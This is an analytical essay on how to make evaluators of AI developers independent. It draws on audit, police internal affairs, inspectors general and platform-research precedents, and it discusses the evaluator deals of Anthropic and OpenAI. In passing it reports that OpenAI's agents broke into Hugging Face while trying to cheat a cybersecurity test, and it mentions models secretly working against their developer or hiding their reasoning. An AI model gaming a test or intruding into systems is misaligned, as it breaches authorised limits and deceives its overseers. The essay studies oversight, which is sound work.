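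Companies have long hired their own financial auditors. The usual warning is Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committees the choice of auditor and also restricted such consulting work, but AI developers have no equivalent restriction.

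### METR and Accenture

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Accenture, a consulting company, are paid for evaluations in different ways. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That policy covers its work on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

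Accenture is in a very different position. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply its first embedded evaluators, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they formed a partnership in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the evaluation effort over five years. At $200 million a year, Anthropic's share would be several times what Meta has spent on the Oversight Board.

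On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set out three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

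The letter's three conditions would allow a developer to pay an evaluator a large fixed sum each year, as long as the contract didn't link the sum to the results. But the evaluator would still want the contract renewed. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing the evaluation work, so the fee worries me less than the joint business group does. If a harsh report on Anthropic's models put off customers, Accenture would lose sales too.

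Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. It said it paid Accenture because the work was urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It is also talking to METR about a pilot that METR would fund itself.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have conflicts of interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks had taken a side in the debate over AI regulation, but his objection deserves an answer. A philanthropist may own shares in a developer, have friends there, or hold firm views on how dangerous AI is, and an evaluator who depends on that philanthropist has a reason not to disappoint them. Philanthropists also affect which questions get studied. A donor who mainly fears that AI will escape human control may fund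 model tests generously but see little point in studying a developer's lobbying.

METR's arrangement still seems clearly better for a report on one developer, because the developer can't punish METR by withholding a fee. METR could improve it by publishing the size of each large donation and the donor's holdings in AI companies. METR also needs the developer's cooperation to get access, which money can't secure.

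### Levies and endowments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each large company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors so that none worked too long with one company.

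The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment also introduced spot checks on the auditors' work, so these results can't be attributed to the change in payment alone. A chimney reading is also much easier to check than a judgement about an AI model.

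A pooled fund would have other problems with AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a handful of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies, so the fund would have few assessors to rotate. A levy on capital spending would also charge developers that build datacentres more than those that rent their computing. And if the levy is voluntary, a company can leave after a bad report, so the funding would again depend on the company's promise to pay. Congress avoided this problem with the US board that supervises company auditors by charging listed companies and brokers a compulsory fee to fund it.

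Paying investigators from a pooled fund ends their dependence on one company but may leave them dependent on the industry, which is a problem for research on developers' own power. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which developers founded, to seed the fund. Developers might pay for tests that expose a rival's unsafe model, but they all have reason to avoid a study of whether a few AI companies have too much influence over governments. Outsiders would therefore need a majority on the committee that chooses research topics.

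An endowment is a sum large enough for the investigator to cover its costs from the returns. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, a body that costs $39 million a year needs almost $1 billion. Meta's four contributions to the Oversight Board add up to $323 million. If Meta had paid all of that in at the start, the Board could have spent 4% of it, about $13 million a year, more or less forever. The Board would have been much smaller, but it wouldn't have needed to ask Meta for the 2026 top-up.

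An endowed investigator can also become complacent, because nobody can cut its budget for poor work. The trustees would need the power to replace its head for bad performance. The endowment shouldn't consist of the developer's own shares, because a damaging finding could then reduce the investigator's income.

For a small unit inside a developer, a rolling fund would probably be enough. The developer would put three years' budget into a trust at the start and add a year's budget every January. If it stopped paying, the researchers would have about two years' funding left to finish their work, and the trustees would have to announce the missed payment. Even at $1 million a year for each researcher, including computing, a unit of 15 would need $45 million in the trust, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic plans to invest in its work with Accenture. Someone other than the company would have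 to appoint the trustees. The head of the unit should also have the right, as inspectors general do, to tell an outside body in writing that the budget is too small for the research plan.

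## Whether colleagues can judge colleagues

Investigators with secure jobs and protected budgets can still have personal, career or financial reasons to avoid damaging findings. They may be reluctant to harm people they have worked beside. They may also expect to return to the unit under investigation, or to need its managers' goodwill. If they have a financial stake in the organisation, such as shares, they lose money when a finding damages it.

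An investigator can have one of these ties without the others. A detective on a short posting to internal affairs will soon need a precinct willing to take him back, but he has no ownership stake in the police force. An engineer about to retire has no career left to protect, but she may have most of her savings in her employer's shares. Police internal affairs is the best place to study loyalty and careers, because officers rely on each other for their safety and researchers have counted thousands of complaints against them.

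### How a complaint can fail

*Management of Police Misconduct Investigations* (Ba, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023), an unfinished draft, traces complaints through the police forces of New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. It divides the process into five stages: the encounter between officer and civilian, the filing of the complaint, a quick review that categorizes it, the investigation and finding, and charges and discipline.

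Filing a complaint against the police can be hard. The Christopher Commission's *Report of the Independent Commission* (1991), which followed the beating of Rodney King, described Los Angeles officers who discouraged complaints by being uncooperative or making people wait a long time. Many heavily Latino divisions often had nobody available who could take a complaint in Spanish. King's brother tried unsuccessfully to complain about the beating.

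Someone then decides what kind of complaint it is and who should investigate it. In Los Angeles, a captain in internal affairs could keep a case or send it to the accused officer's division, but internal affairs had the resources to keep only a few. In Philadelphia, a complaint's category could hide how serious it was. Ba and colleagues read the force's internal memos for 2017 and found that 36% of the complaints it publicly listed as "departmental violations" alleged constitutional violations, such as improper searches and arrests. Another 18% alleged property crimes such as theft.

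Philadelphia's internal affairs unit took an average of 181 days to finish a report in 2017, about twice the legal limit, and many inquiries ended because the civilian had missed one step of a long process. When investigators reached a conclusion, they commonly rejected an allegation because the officer denied it, because they couldn't corroborate it or because they gave more weight to the officer's account. Lack of corroboration is a good reason to reject an allegation. Loyalty could easily influence the decision to believe officers over civilians, but investigators may also do so because they have seen unreliable complaints.

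Police officers may go undisciplined even when investigators sustain a complaint against them. In New York, about a third of the allegations sustained between 2015 and 2020 led to no recorded discipline, and in some forces the chief can overrule a finding.

### Los Angeles and the independent witness

Between 1986 and 1990, the Los Angeles Police Department sustained 42 of the public's 2,152 allegations of excessive force by its officers, or 2%. Including allegations of improper tactics, it sustained 103 of 3,419, or 3% (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

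The Christopher Commission reviewed more than 700 complaint files to find out why. When the department didn't sustain a complaint about force or tactics, it cited a lack of independent witnesses 55% of the time. But commanders had no uniform rule for deciding who was independent. The department treated one bystander as an "interested" party because he had reported seeing officers use force on somebody else, yet it often counted officers at the scene as independent.

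Commanders also ignored physical evidence. One man said police had beaten him while he sat handcuffed in a patrol car. A photograph from the scene showed only a minor cut on his lip, but his booking photograph showed severe injuries to his head and face, and one of his teeth was found on the car's back seat. The commanding officer mentioned none of this and didn't sustain the complaint.

Loyalty also kept evidence from reaching investigators. The commission called the officers' "code of silence" perhaps the greatest single barrier to investigating complaints. Prosecutors who charged three officers with vandalism after a drug raid called 16 other officers as witnesses, and the judge said he couldn't think of a case with more false testimony. One officer who confirmed a suspect's account of a beating in a holding cell had to leave the department.

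The Christopher Commission also found that the civilian Police Commission, which was supposed to oversee the department, relied on a serving officer to criticise his own superiors. This officer ran the Police Commission's staff, normally for two to three years, and the chief of police then decided his next transfer and promotion. The Christopher Commission concluded that he lacked the independence to criticise them.

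Internal affairs generally did better work than the accused officer's own division, so some distance from the accused helped even inside the same force. The commission therefore wanted internal affairs to investigate all complaints of excessive force and a civilian inspector general to audit the results. It rejected a fully external review board partly because it expected officers to close ranks against one. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) objected that colleagues would still be investigating colleagues.

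### New York and the promotion track

The Mollen Commission's *Commission Report* (1994) described an internal affairs division that hardly investigated serious corruption. The commission spent 22 months investigating officers such as Michael Dowd, who dealt drugs and protected major traffickers. In dozens of interviews, police officers admitted that they wouldn't openly report a colleague as corrupt as Dowd, though almost all would silently hope for his arrest.

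The commission found that most officers who volunteered for internal affairs wanted a quick promotion. They therefore had good reason not to embarrass the commanders who could promote them. One internal affairs detective testified that the division's commanders "didn't want us to be effective". Daniel Sullivan, the senior uniformed officer in charge of corruption controls, said that the department was "paranoid over bad press" and that precincts had got the message not to fight corruption too aggressively.

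The department also kept some cases from prosecutors and out of the official records. The commission discussed a "Tickler File" as one of the filing systems that concealed corruption. In its interim report, the commission had already accused an anti-corruption unit of hiding information from prosecutors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation of N.Y. Police Hits ‘Blue Wall of Reluctance’*.

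Yet the final report accused no senior officer of knowingly ignoring a specific case, as the Los Angeles Times' *Some N.Y. Police Labeled Invidious as ‘Street Gangs’* pointed out. Senior officers could leave corruption undiscovered in less incriminating ways. The department often placed undercover officers in the precincts with the least corruption and closed investigations early. Investigators spent more than half their time on other work, and almost half of them had never taken the compulsory basic course. Some of this was probably ordinary neglect, but the commission thought the neglect suited commanders, since a weak unit was unlikely to uncover a scandal that would hurt their careers.

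New York replaced the division with an Internal Affairs Bureau in 1993, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Police Practices and Civil Rights in New York City*. The bureau could draft supervisors who had applied for detective work, typically for two years. This is a sensible way to get capable investigators, but their careers remain tied to the rest of the department because they will soon go back to it. In 1995 the mayor added an outside monitor, the Commission to Combat Police Corruption. Its *Sixth Annual Report* (2001) describes five unpaid commissioners, all of whom the mayor appoints. The commission later surveyed former internal affairs officers to find out what affected the bureau's ability to recruit and keep people.

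### Outside review in eight cities

Both commissions studied departments in the middle of a scandal. Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, compared eight departments in more ordinary circumstances: Fort Wayne, Columbus, Colorado Springs, St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte, Portland and Albuquerque. They collected two years of civilian complaints from each, between 2004 and 2008, and counted each allegation against each officer separately. The departments had investigated 5,563 of these allegations and sustained 609, or 10.9%. They sustained 21 of the 1,108 allegations of improper force, or 1.9%, almost exactly the Los Angeles rate two decades earlier.

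In Fort Wayne and Columbus, internal affairs investigated every complaint and no civilian body checked the results. In St. Petersburg, Knoxville and Charlotte, internal affairs or the officer's commanders investigated, and a citizen board then reviewed the outcome or heard an appeal but did not investigate. After adjusting for the type of allegation, Terrill and Ingram found that the odds of a sustained finding were 78% higher in the three cities with boards than in the two without. If internal affairs alone would sustain 10% of complaints, odds 78% higher would mean sustaining about 16.5%.

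St. Petersburg, Knoxville and Charlotte together sustained about 19% of allegations, against 12% in Fort Wayne and Columbus. The most likely explanation is that investigators are more careful when they know an outsider may read the file. But three cities are a small sample, and St. Petersburg, which sustained 29%, accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the figure drops to 14%. Knoxville and Charlotte were still significantly more likely than Columbus to sustain a complaint of the same type, so the effect doesn't depend on St. Petersburg alone.

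Replacing the investigators seems to have mattered less. Albuquerque had an independent office that investigated serious allegations itself, and Terrill and Ingram found that independent investigators were no more likely than internal affairs to sustain a complaint. The odds of a complaint being sustained were 39% lower when an officer's own commanders investigated than when internal affairs did. This fits what the Christopher Commission saw in its files.

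Investigators may not feel equally loyal to every colleague. In one study that adjusted for age, experience and other differences, Black officers received about 75% more sustained findings than white officers, and men received 37% fewer than women. The study can't show whether investigators treated Black and female officers more harshly or whether those officers' assignments and conduct differed.

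Some governments have since moved away from outside review. Florida, where St. Petersburg is, barred its cities in 2024 from setting up civilian oversight of misconduct investigations. A police chief may still appoint a board to review policies. In May 2025 the US Justice Department dropped lawsuits that would have put the police in Louisville and Minneapolis under court-supervised reform.

### Why a sustain rate can mislead

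National figures show the opposite of what the eight-city study found. Matthew Hickman's 2006 analysis of national data, which Terrill and Ingram cite, found that police departments with a civilian review board sustained 6% of complaints about use of force, while departments without one sustained 11%.

A lower rate of sustained complaints doesn't prove that the boards protected officers. Suppose a city sustains 11 of 100 force complaints a year and then opens a review board. Residents trust the board more than the police station, so they file 300 complaints, many with little evidence, and the city sustains 18. The rate has fallen from 11% to 6%, but the city now sustains over 60% more complaints. A city may also create a board because its police already have serious problems. And many complaints come down to one person's word against another's, so even an impartial investigator would leave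 many of them unproven.

The figures Ba and colleagues collected for 2015 to 2020 show how much the share of allegations sustained depends on which allegations are counted. The last column divides the number sustained by the number investigated.

| City | Who investigates | Civilian allegations | Not investigated or halted | Sustained, of all | Sustained, of those investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
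| New York | A civilian board | 46,717 | 5.3% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Chicago | Mostly internal affairs or a civilian office | 62,067 | 38.2% | 11.6% | 18.8% |
| Philadelphia | Internal affairs | 10,953 | 3.7% | 13.5% | 14.0% |

Philadelphia has the highest rate across all allegations, while Chicago has the highest across those investigated. New York's civilian board has the lowest rate on both measures, but this is weak evidence of how independent it is. Chicago's investigators drop nearly two-fifths of allegations before investigating, so the ones they keep may be stronger.

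An average can also hide which kinds of complaint succeed. Philadelphia sustained 29% of allegations of departmental violations, 1.4% of allegations of physical or sexual abuse, and no civil rights allegations in the whole period. The force was under a court agreement over racial bias in its stops at the time, so it's hard to believe that every civil rights allegation was false or impossible to prove. A unit could raise its overall rate by proving many minor breaches and not pursuing serious ones.

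A better test of independence would be to give outsiders a random sample of closed files and count how often they disagree with the result. They should also see the complaints that nobody investigated.

### Whether internal investigations change behaviour

An internal investigation, independent or not, might do some good if it made officers more careful. Mikdash (2023) tested this in the working paper *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force*, which studied one of the 30 largest US cities, which she agreed not to name. Call takers there had to send the nearest officer to an emergency call, so officers under investigation couldn't choose quieter work. She compared what officers did on calls just before and just after a complaint, and also compared them with officers who had no complaint at the time.

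Investigations had no detectable effect on the number of arrests or the use of force, even when internal affairs sustained the complaint or the department suspended the officer. The estimates rule out a fall in the use of force of more than 25%, but not a smaller one.

Internal affairs may still be useful despite these results. Only about 1% of the sustained complaints in the main sample concerned excessive force, and the most common response was counselling. Counselling an officer for gossiping is unlikely to make him less violent. Mikdash also couldn't compare her city with one that had no internal affairs unit, where every officer might behave worse. In an earlier study that she discusses, Rozema and Schanzenbach found that officers received fewer complaints after a civilian's allegation against them was sustained. Still, a company that investigates its own power shouldn't assume that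 an adverse finding from colleagues will change anyone's conduct.

### Auditors who become managers

Companies often use internal audit as a training ground. A promising employee spends two or three years there and then moves into management, perhaps in a department they recently audited. The career tie is much the same as in New York's internal affairs division.

*Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, a 2015 article by Margaret Christ and three colleagues, found lower-quality financial reporting at companies that rotated their auditors this way, although certain controls, such as an effective audit committee, could offset the difference. William Messier and colleagues found in 2011 that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground. Companies that rotate auditors may differ from others in ways that these comparisons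 missed, but outside auditors in an experiment also considered internal auditors less objective, though no less competent, when the company used internal audit as a training ground.

The usual defence of rotation is that it brings knowledge. People from the business know where the problems are, and managers who have worked in audit understand why controls matter. An auditor who had once sold accounts in a Wells Fargo branch might have realised sooner why so many employees were cheating. But rotation also creates conflicts of interest. The profession's standards presume that auditors' objectivity is impaired when they review an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, but set no similar limit on reviewing a department they hope to join next year.

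### Shares, friends and belief at AI developers

AI developers pay many of their researchers partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. If a researcher holds $2 million in shares and her report prompts a competition case that reduces the company's value by 5%, she loses $100,000. Few reports would have an effect that large, but she also gains from the power she is studying, because a company is worth more when its customers can't leave.

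Other fields limit this conflict by restricting share ownership. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars outside auditors from directly owning any shares in a company whose accounts they work on. US officials generally can't take part in a case involving a listed company if they own more than $15,000 of its shares. Jack Clark, the head of the Anthropic Institute, presumably owns far more than that in Anthropic shares. Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, but they may still want their shares to gain value so that they have more to give.

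People can act against their financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares. But a research unit shouldn't have to rely on finding people who would do what Kokotajlo did.

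Career worries can make it hard for colleagues to judge each other, mainly because the field is so small. Only a few organisations employ people who can study the most capable models, and those people tend to know each other. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did Beth Barnes, who founded METR. A researcher who criticises one developer may later need its staff as coauthors or referees, or may apply to it for a job. Outside evaluators can have the same worry, so moving the work outside the company doesn't remove it.

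Sincere belief in the company's mission is an especially hard form of loyalty to notice. A researcher at Anthropic might think the world is safer if a careful company leads the field. She might then soften a finding that Anthropic has too much power, with a clear conscience, because it would seem to help less careful rivals. New York's police could have made a similar argument, since scandals damage the public trust that officers need to do their jobs. But people who care about a mission can also be the first to object when their employer departs from it. Kokotajlo seems to be an example.

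Sometimes all these ties favor the same choice. In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal. Many presumably admired him and believed in the company's work, and their colleagues were signing too. The dispute had also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. We can't tell from the letter how much each of these reasons mattered.

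### Which remedies fit which ties

Outside review of inside work is probably the best remedy for bias from loyalty and belief, although the police evidence for it is modest. A developer could keep its own researchers and give a small outside panel every finished study, with the underlying data. The panel would also need to see abandoned studies, because a loyal researcher can drop a question more easily than falsify an answer. Most of its members should come from outside the AI field, for example competition economists, bank auditors and political scientists who don't expect to work for a developer. The developer would also have to authorise contact with the panel in writing, so that nobody feared dismissal like that of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

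Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular inquiry, works for personal ties. Someone who managed access to unreleased models last year shouldn't investigate who had access to them, and nobody should investigate a close friend. Recusal doesn't work for people who own shares in the company or believe in its mission, because the unit would be empty if they all stepped aside.

Divestment deals with shares directly, but it can be expensive. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the developer would have to buy a researcher's shares at the latest price when they joined the unit. From then on, it would have to pay them entirely in cash. If the company's value later tripled, the researcher would miss out on the gain, so good candidates might refuse the job. The developer could limit the cost by requiring divestment only from the head of the unit and the people who sign its conclusions.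 Junior staff could keep their shares and disclose them. A higher salary would also help, provided it didn't depend on the company's performance.

A fixed term protects an investigator from dismissal but can make the career tie worse if they return to an ordinary job afterwards. The chief of the Los Angeles police had this influence over the career of the officer who ran the Police Commission's staff. The head of a research unit should therefore serve one long term and then stay away from the teams they investigated for a year or two. US law imposes a similar delay on audit firms, which can't audit a company for a year after a member of the audit team becomes its finance chief. The developer could pay for a year at a university so that the restriction doesn't discourage people from taking the job.

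Engineers could still join the unit for shorter periods, because it needs their knowledge of how the systems work. They could explain access logs and spot implausible answers, while permanent staff wrote the conclusions. The head of the unit, rather than the engineers' former managers, would assess the engineers' work.

The researchers could also guard against their own sincere beliefs by committing to a standard before they see any data. If they were studying who can secretly run an unreleased model without safeguards, they would first write down how many people would be too many and give that number to the outside panel. A researcher who expected to find two people and found twelve would then have trouble deciding that twelve was acceptable.

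## Access to evidence and the right to publish

A researcher who has specified how many people should be able to run an unreleased model still needs the company's logs to count how many actually can, and may need the company's permission to share the result.

Access means the ability to read an organisation's records and question its people. An investigator with a right of access can turn to a court, a legislature or a board if the organisation refuses. An investigator with access by invitation sees what the organisation decides to show, and the organisation can withdraw the invitation. Publication terms come in three main strengths:

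- No approval. The investigator publishes when ready, though the organisation may get an advance copy to correct errors.
- Redaction on listed grounds. The organisation can remove certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets, but can't stop the report or change its conclusions.
- Veto. Nothing comes out unless the organisation agrees.

Police internal affairs units have strong access to evidence but often publish little. A police force can generally order an officer to answer its investigators' questions or lose the job, although prosecutors can't use those answers against the officer. Until its repeal in 2020, section 50-a of New York's Civil Rights Law kept officers' disciplinary records confidential, so residents usually couldn't find out what the investigators had concluded.

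Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions without Meta's approval but depends on Meta for the facts. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The questions it refused included how the design of the news feed affected the visibility of Trump's posts and whether Facebook had studied this. The Board was able to tell the public about the refusal, but it still lacked the information it had asked for.

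### Inspectors general and "all records"

The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general access to all records and other material available to their agency that relate to its programmes. They don't have to show evidence of wrongdoing first. They can also subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. Most can't subpoena witnesses, however, so an official can often avoid an interview by resigning.

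From 2010, the FBI's lawyers argued that laws on wiretaps, grand juries and consumer credit reports prevented the bureau from giving some records to the Justice Department's inspector general. The attorney general or the deputy attorney general then granted permission case by case. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, usually got the records, but late and only with permission from the leaders of the department he was investigating. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about similar obstacles at several agencies.

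In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch, sided largely with the FBI. It concluded that the department could hand over the protected records for many of the inspector general's reviews but not all, because Congress had not clearly stated that "all records" overrode the older laws. Congress made this clear in the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which Barack Obama signed in December 2016. The act gives inspectors general access regardless of any other law, unless that law mentions them and expressly limits their access. Inspectors general outside the Justice Department still need the attorney general's consent for grand jury material.

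The dispute took six years to settle, even though the statute contained the word "all". A contract that promises an investigator "all relevant information" would be even weaker than the statute if the company's lawyers decided what was relevant. A safer contract would list the exceptions, give the investigator access to everything else and let someone outside the company settle disagreements.

Inspectors general also have strong rights to report. Every six months, they send the agency head a report. The head can add comments but can't change the text, and must forward it to Congress within 30 days. Under the 2016 law, the report must include any attempt to interfere with the inspector general's independence, such as a long delay in handing over records. Inspectors general must also post their recommendations online within three days of sending the final version to the agency, leaving out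 anything the law protects from disclosure.

An inspector general who discovers a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem reports it to the agency head in a "seven-day letter", which the agency head must pass to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general rarely use these letters. In October 2019 Charles Sheehan, the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, used one to complain that the agency's chief of staff had refused to cooperate fully with his office. The agency's head forwarded the letter with a legal opinion disputing it, so Congress heard both sides within days, while the inquiry was still open.

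### Research by permission

Outside academics have no such right to a company's records, so they have to ask. Meta's research on the 2020 US election is the best-documented case. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 outside academics who worked with Meta's researchers. In one experiment, Meta gave volunteers a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. In another, it removed reshared posts, and in another, it reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 people. The changes altered what people saw, but the researchers detected no effect on political polarisation over about three months.

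The academics took no pay from Meta, and both groups registered their methods in advance. Meta could object to the text only on privacy or legal grounds. These publication terms were strong, but Meta's staff ran the analyses on the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against copying it.

A later dispute supports his caution. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes around the election, including some to its ranking system to reduce misinformation, and that some of these changes overlapped with the experiments. The ranked feed that the academics studied therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual. The comparison between feeds remains valid for those weeks, but it is much less informative about Meta's usual influence,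 which most readers wanted to know about.

Other researchers had worse experiences with Facebook. In August 2021 the company disabled the accounts of a New York University team studying its political advertising, and said the team had broken its privacy rules. A month later, it admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. In Europe, the Digital Services Act now lets researchers vetted by a national regulator demand data from the largest platforms to study risks such as effects on elections. A platform can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator rules on the objection.

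In-house researchers have the best access to evidence but may still have trouble publishing. WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people close to OpenAI, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesman said that the team did rigorous work, including on where disruption might arise, and that OpenAI had widened the team's scope. No suppressed study has become public, so outsiders can't tell how far the claims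 are true. An inspector general in the same position could have told Congress what was missing.

### Two pledges and a dispute over editing

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators as the first step in his plan to slow AI development. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

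In private, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Other proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

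Developers have reason to fear leaks. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But a company that can remove any trade secret from a report can also remove evidence of a problem. If a developer trained a model in a way that rewarded it for hiding its reasoning, for example, the training method would be valuable to rivals and would also be the main reason for concern.

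METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had already encountered this problem when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators adjusted its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got.

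They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and said this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. OpenAI didn't need a veto to influence the report in this way. An evaluator that gets access only by invitation will always have some reason to consider the next invitation, even if its contract gives it complete freedom to publish.

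### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, meaning the details of how Anthropic builds them. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will generally try to share these details after an internal review if there is a strong enough reason, Clubic reports.

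Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the six members of the METR team as they would colleagues who work on alignment risks (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). The six may not share what they learn with other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means fewer people can check the team's work.

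METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR (2026) did a similar review in March, when it read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models and assessed the redactions against four criteria.

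This right to object is probably the most useful part of the agreement, because readers can learn that an evaluator who has read the missing passage thinks they should see it. The right would be stronger if a third party could read the passage and order Anthropic to restore it, since a company may prefer to argue about redactions rather than about the redacted facts.

Still, the terms are much better than what evaluators used to get. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, when METR's predecessor tested GPT-4, it wrote that it couldn't judge the risks reliably without the final version of the model and the chance to retrain it. METR has also shown that it is willing to publish an unfavourable verdict. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

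Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. The company has three tiers of access for evaluators. In the first, they carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish subject to the same redactions as METR. Only the third gives them access close to an employee's, and METR is so far the sole evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access afterwards. A trial period is a reasonable way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but Anthropic also learns during the trial how critical the evaluator is, and it alone decides on promotion. It would be fairer to promote evaluators automatically after a set period unless they had leaked something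 or done poor work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

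Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, reviewing its tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and decides every request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It controls its own text, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category could cover almost everything the staff learn, so limiting redactions to these grounds gives Transluce little protection.

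Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction seems especially damaging. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that some of the worst dangers may arise during internal use, long before release, and that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will at least give its complete findings, including those it can't publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and can take disputes to it.

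Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. According to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

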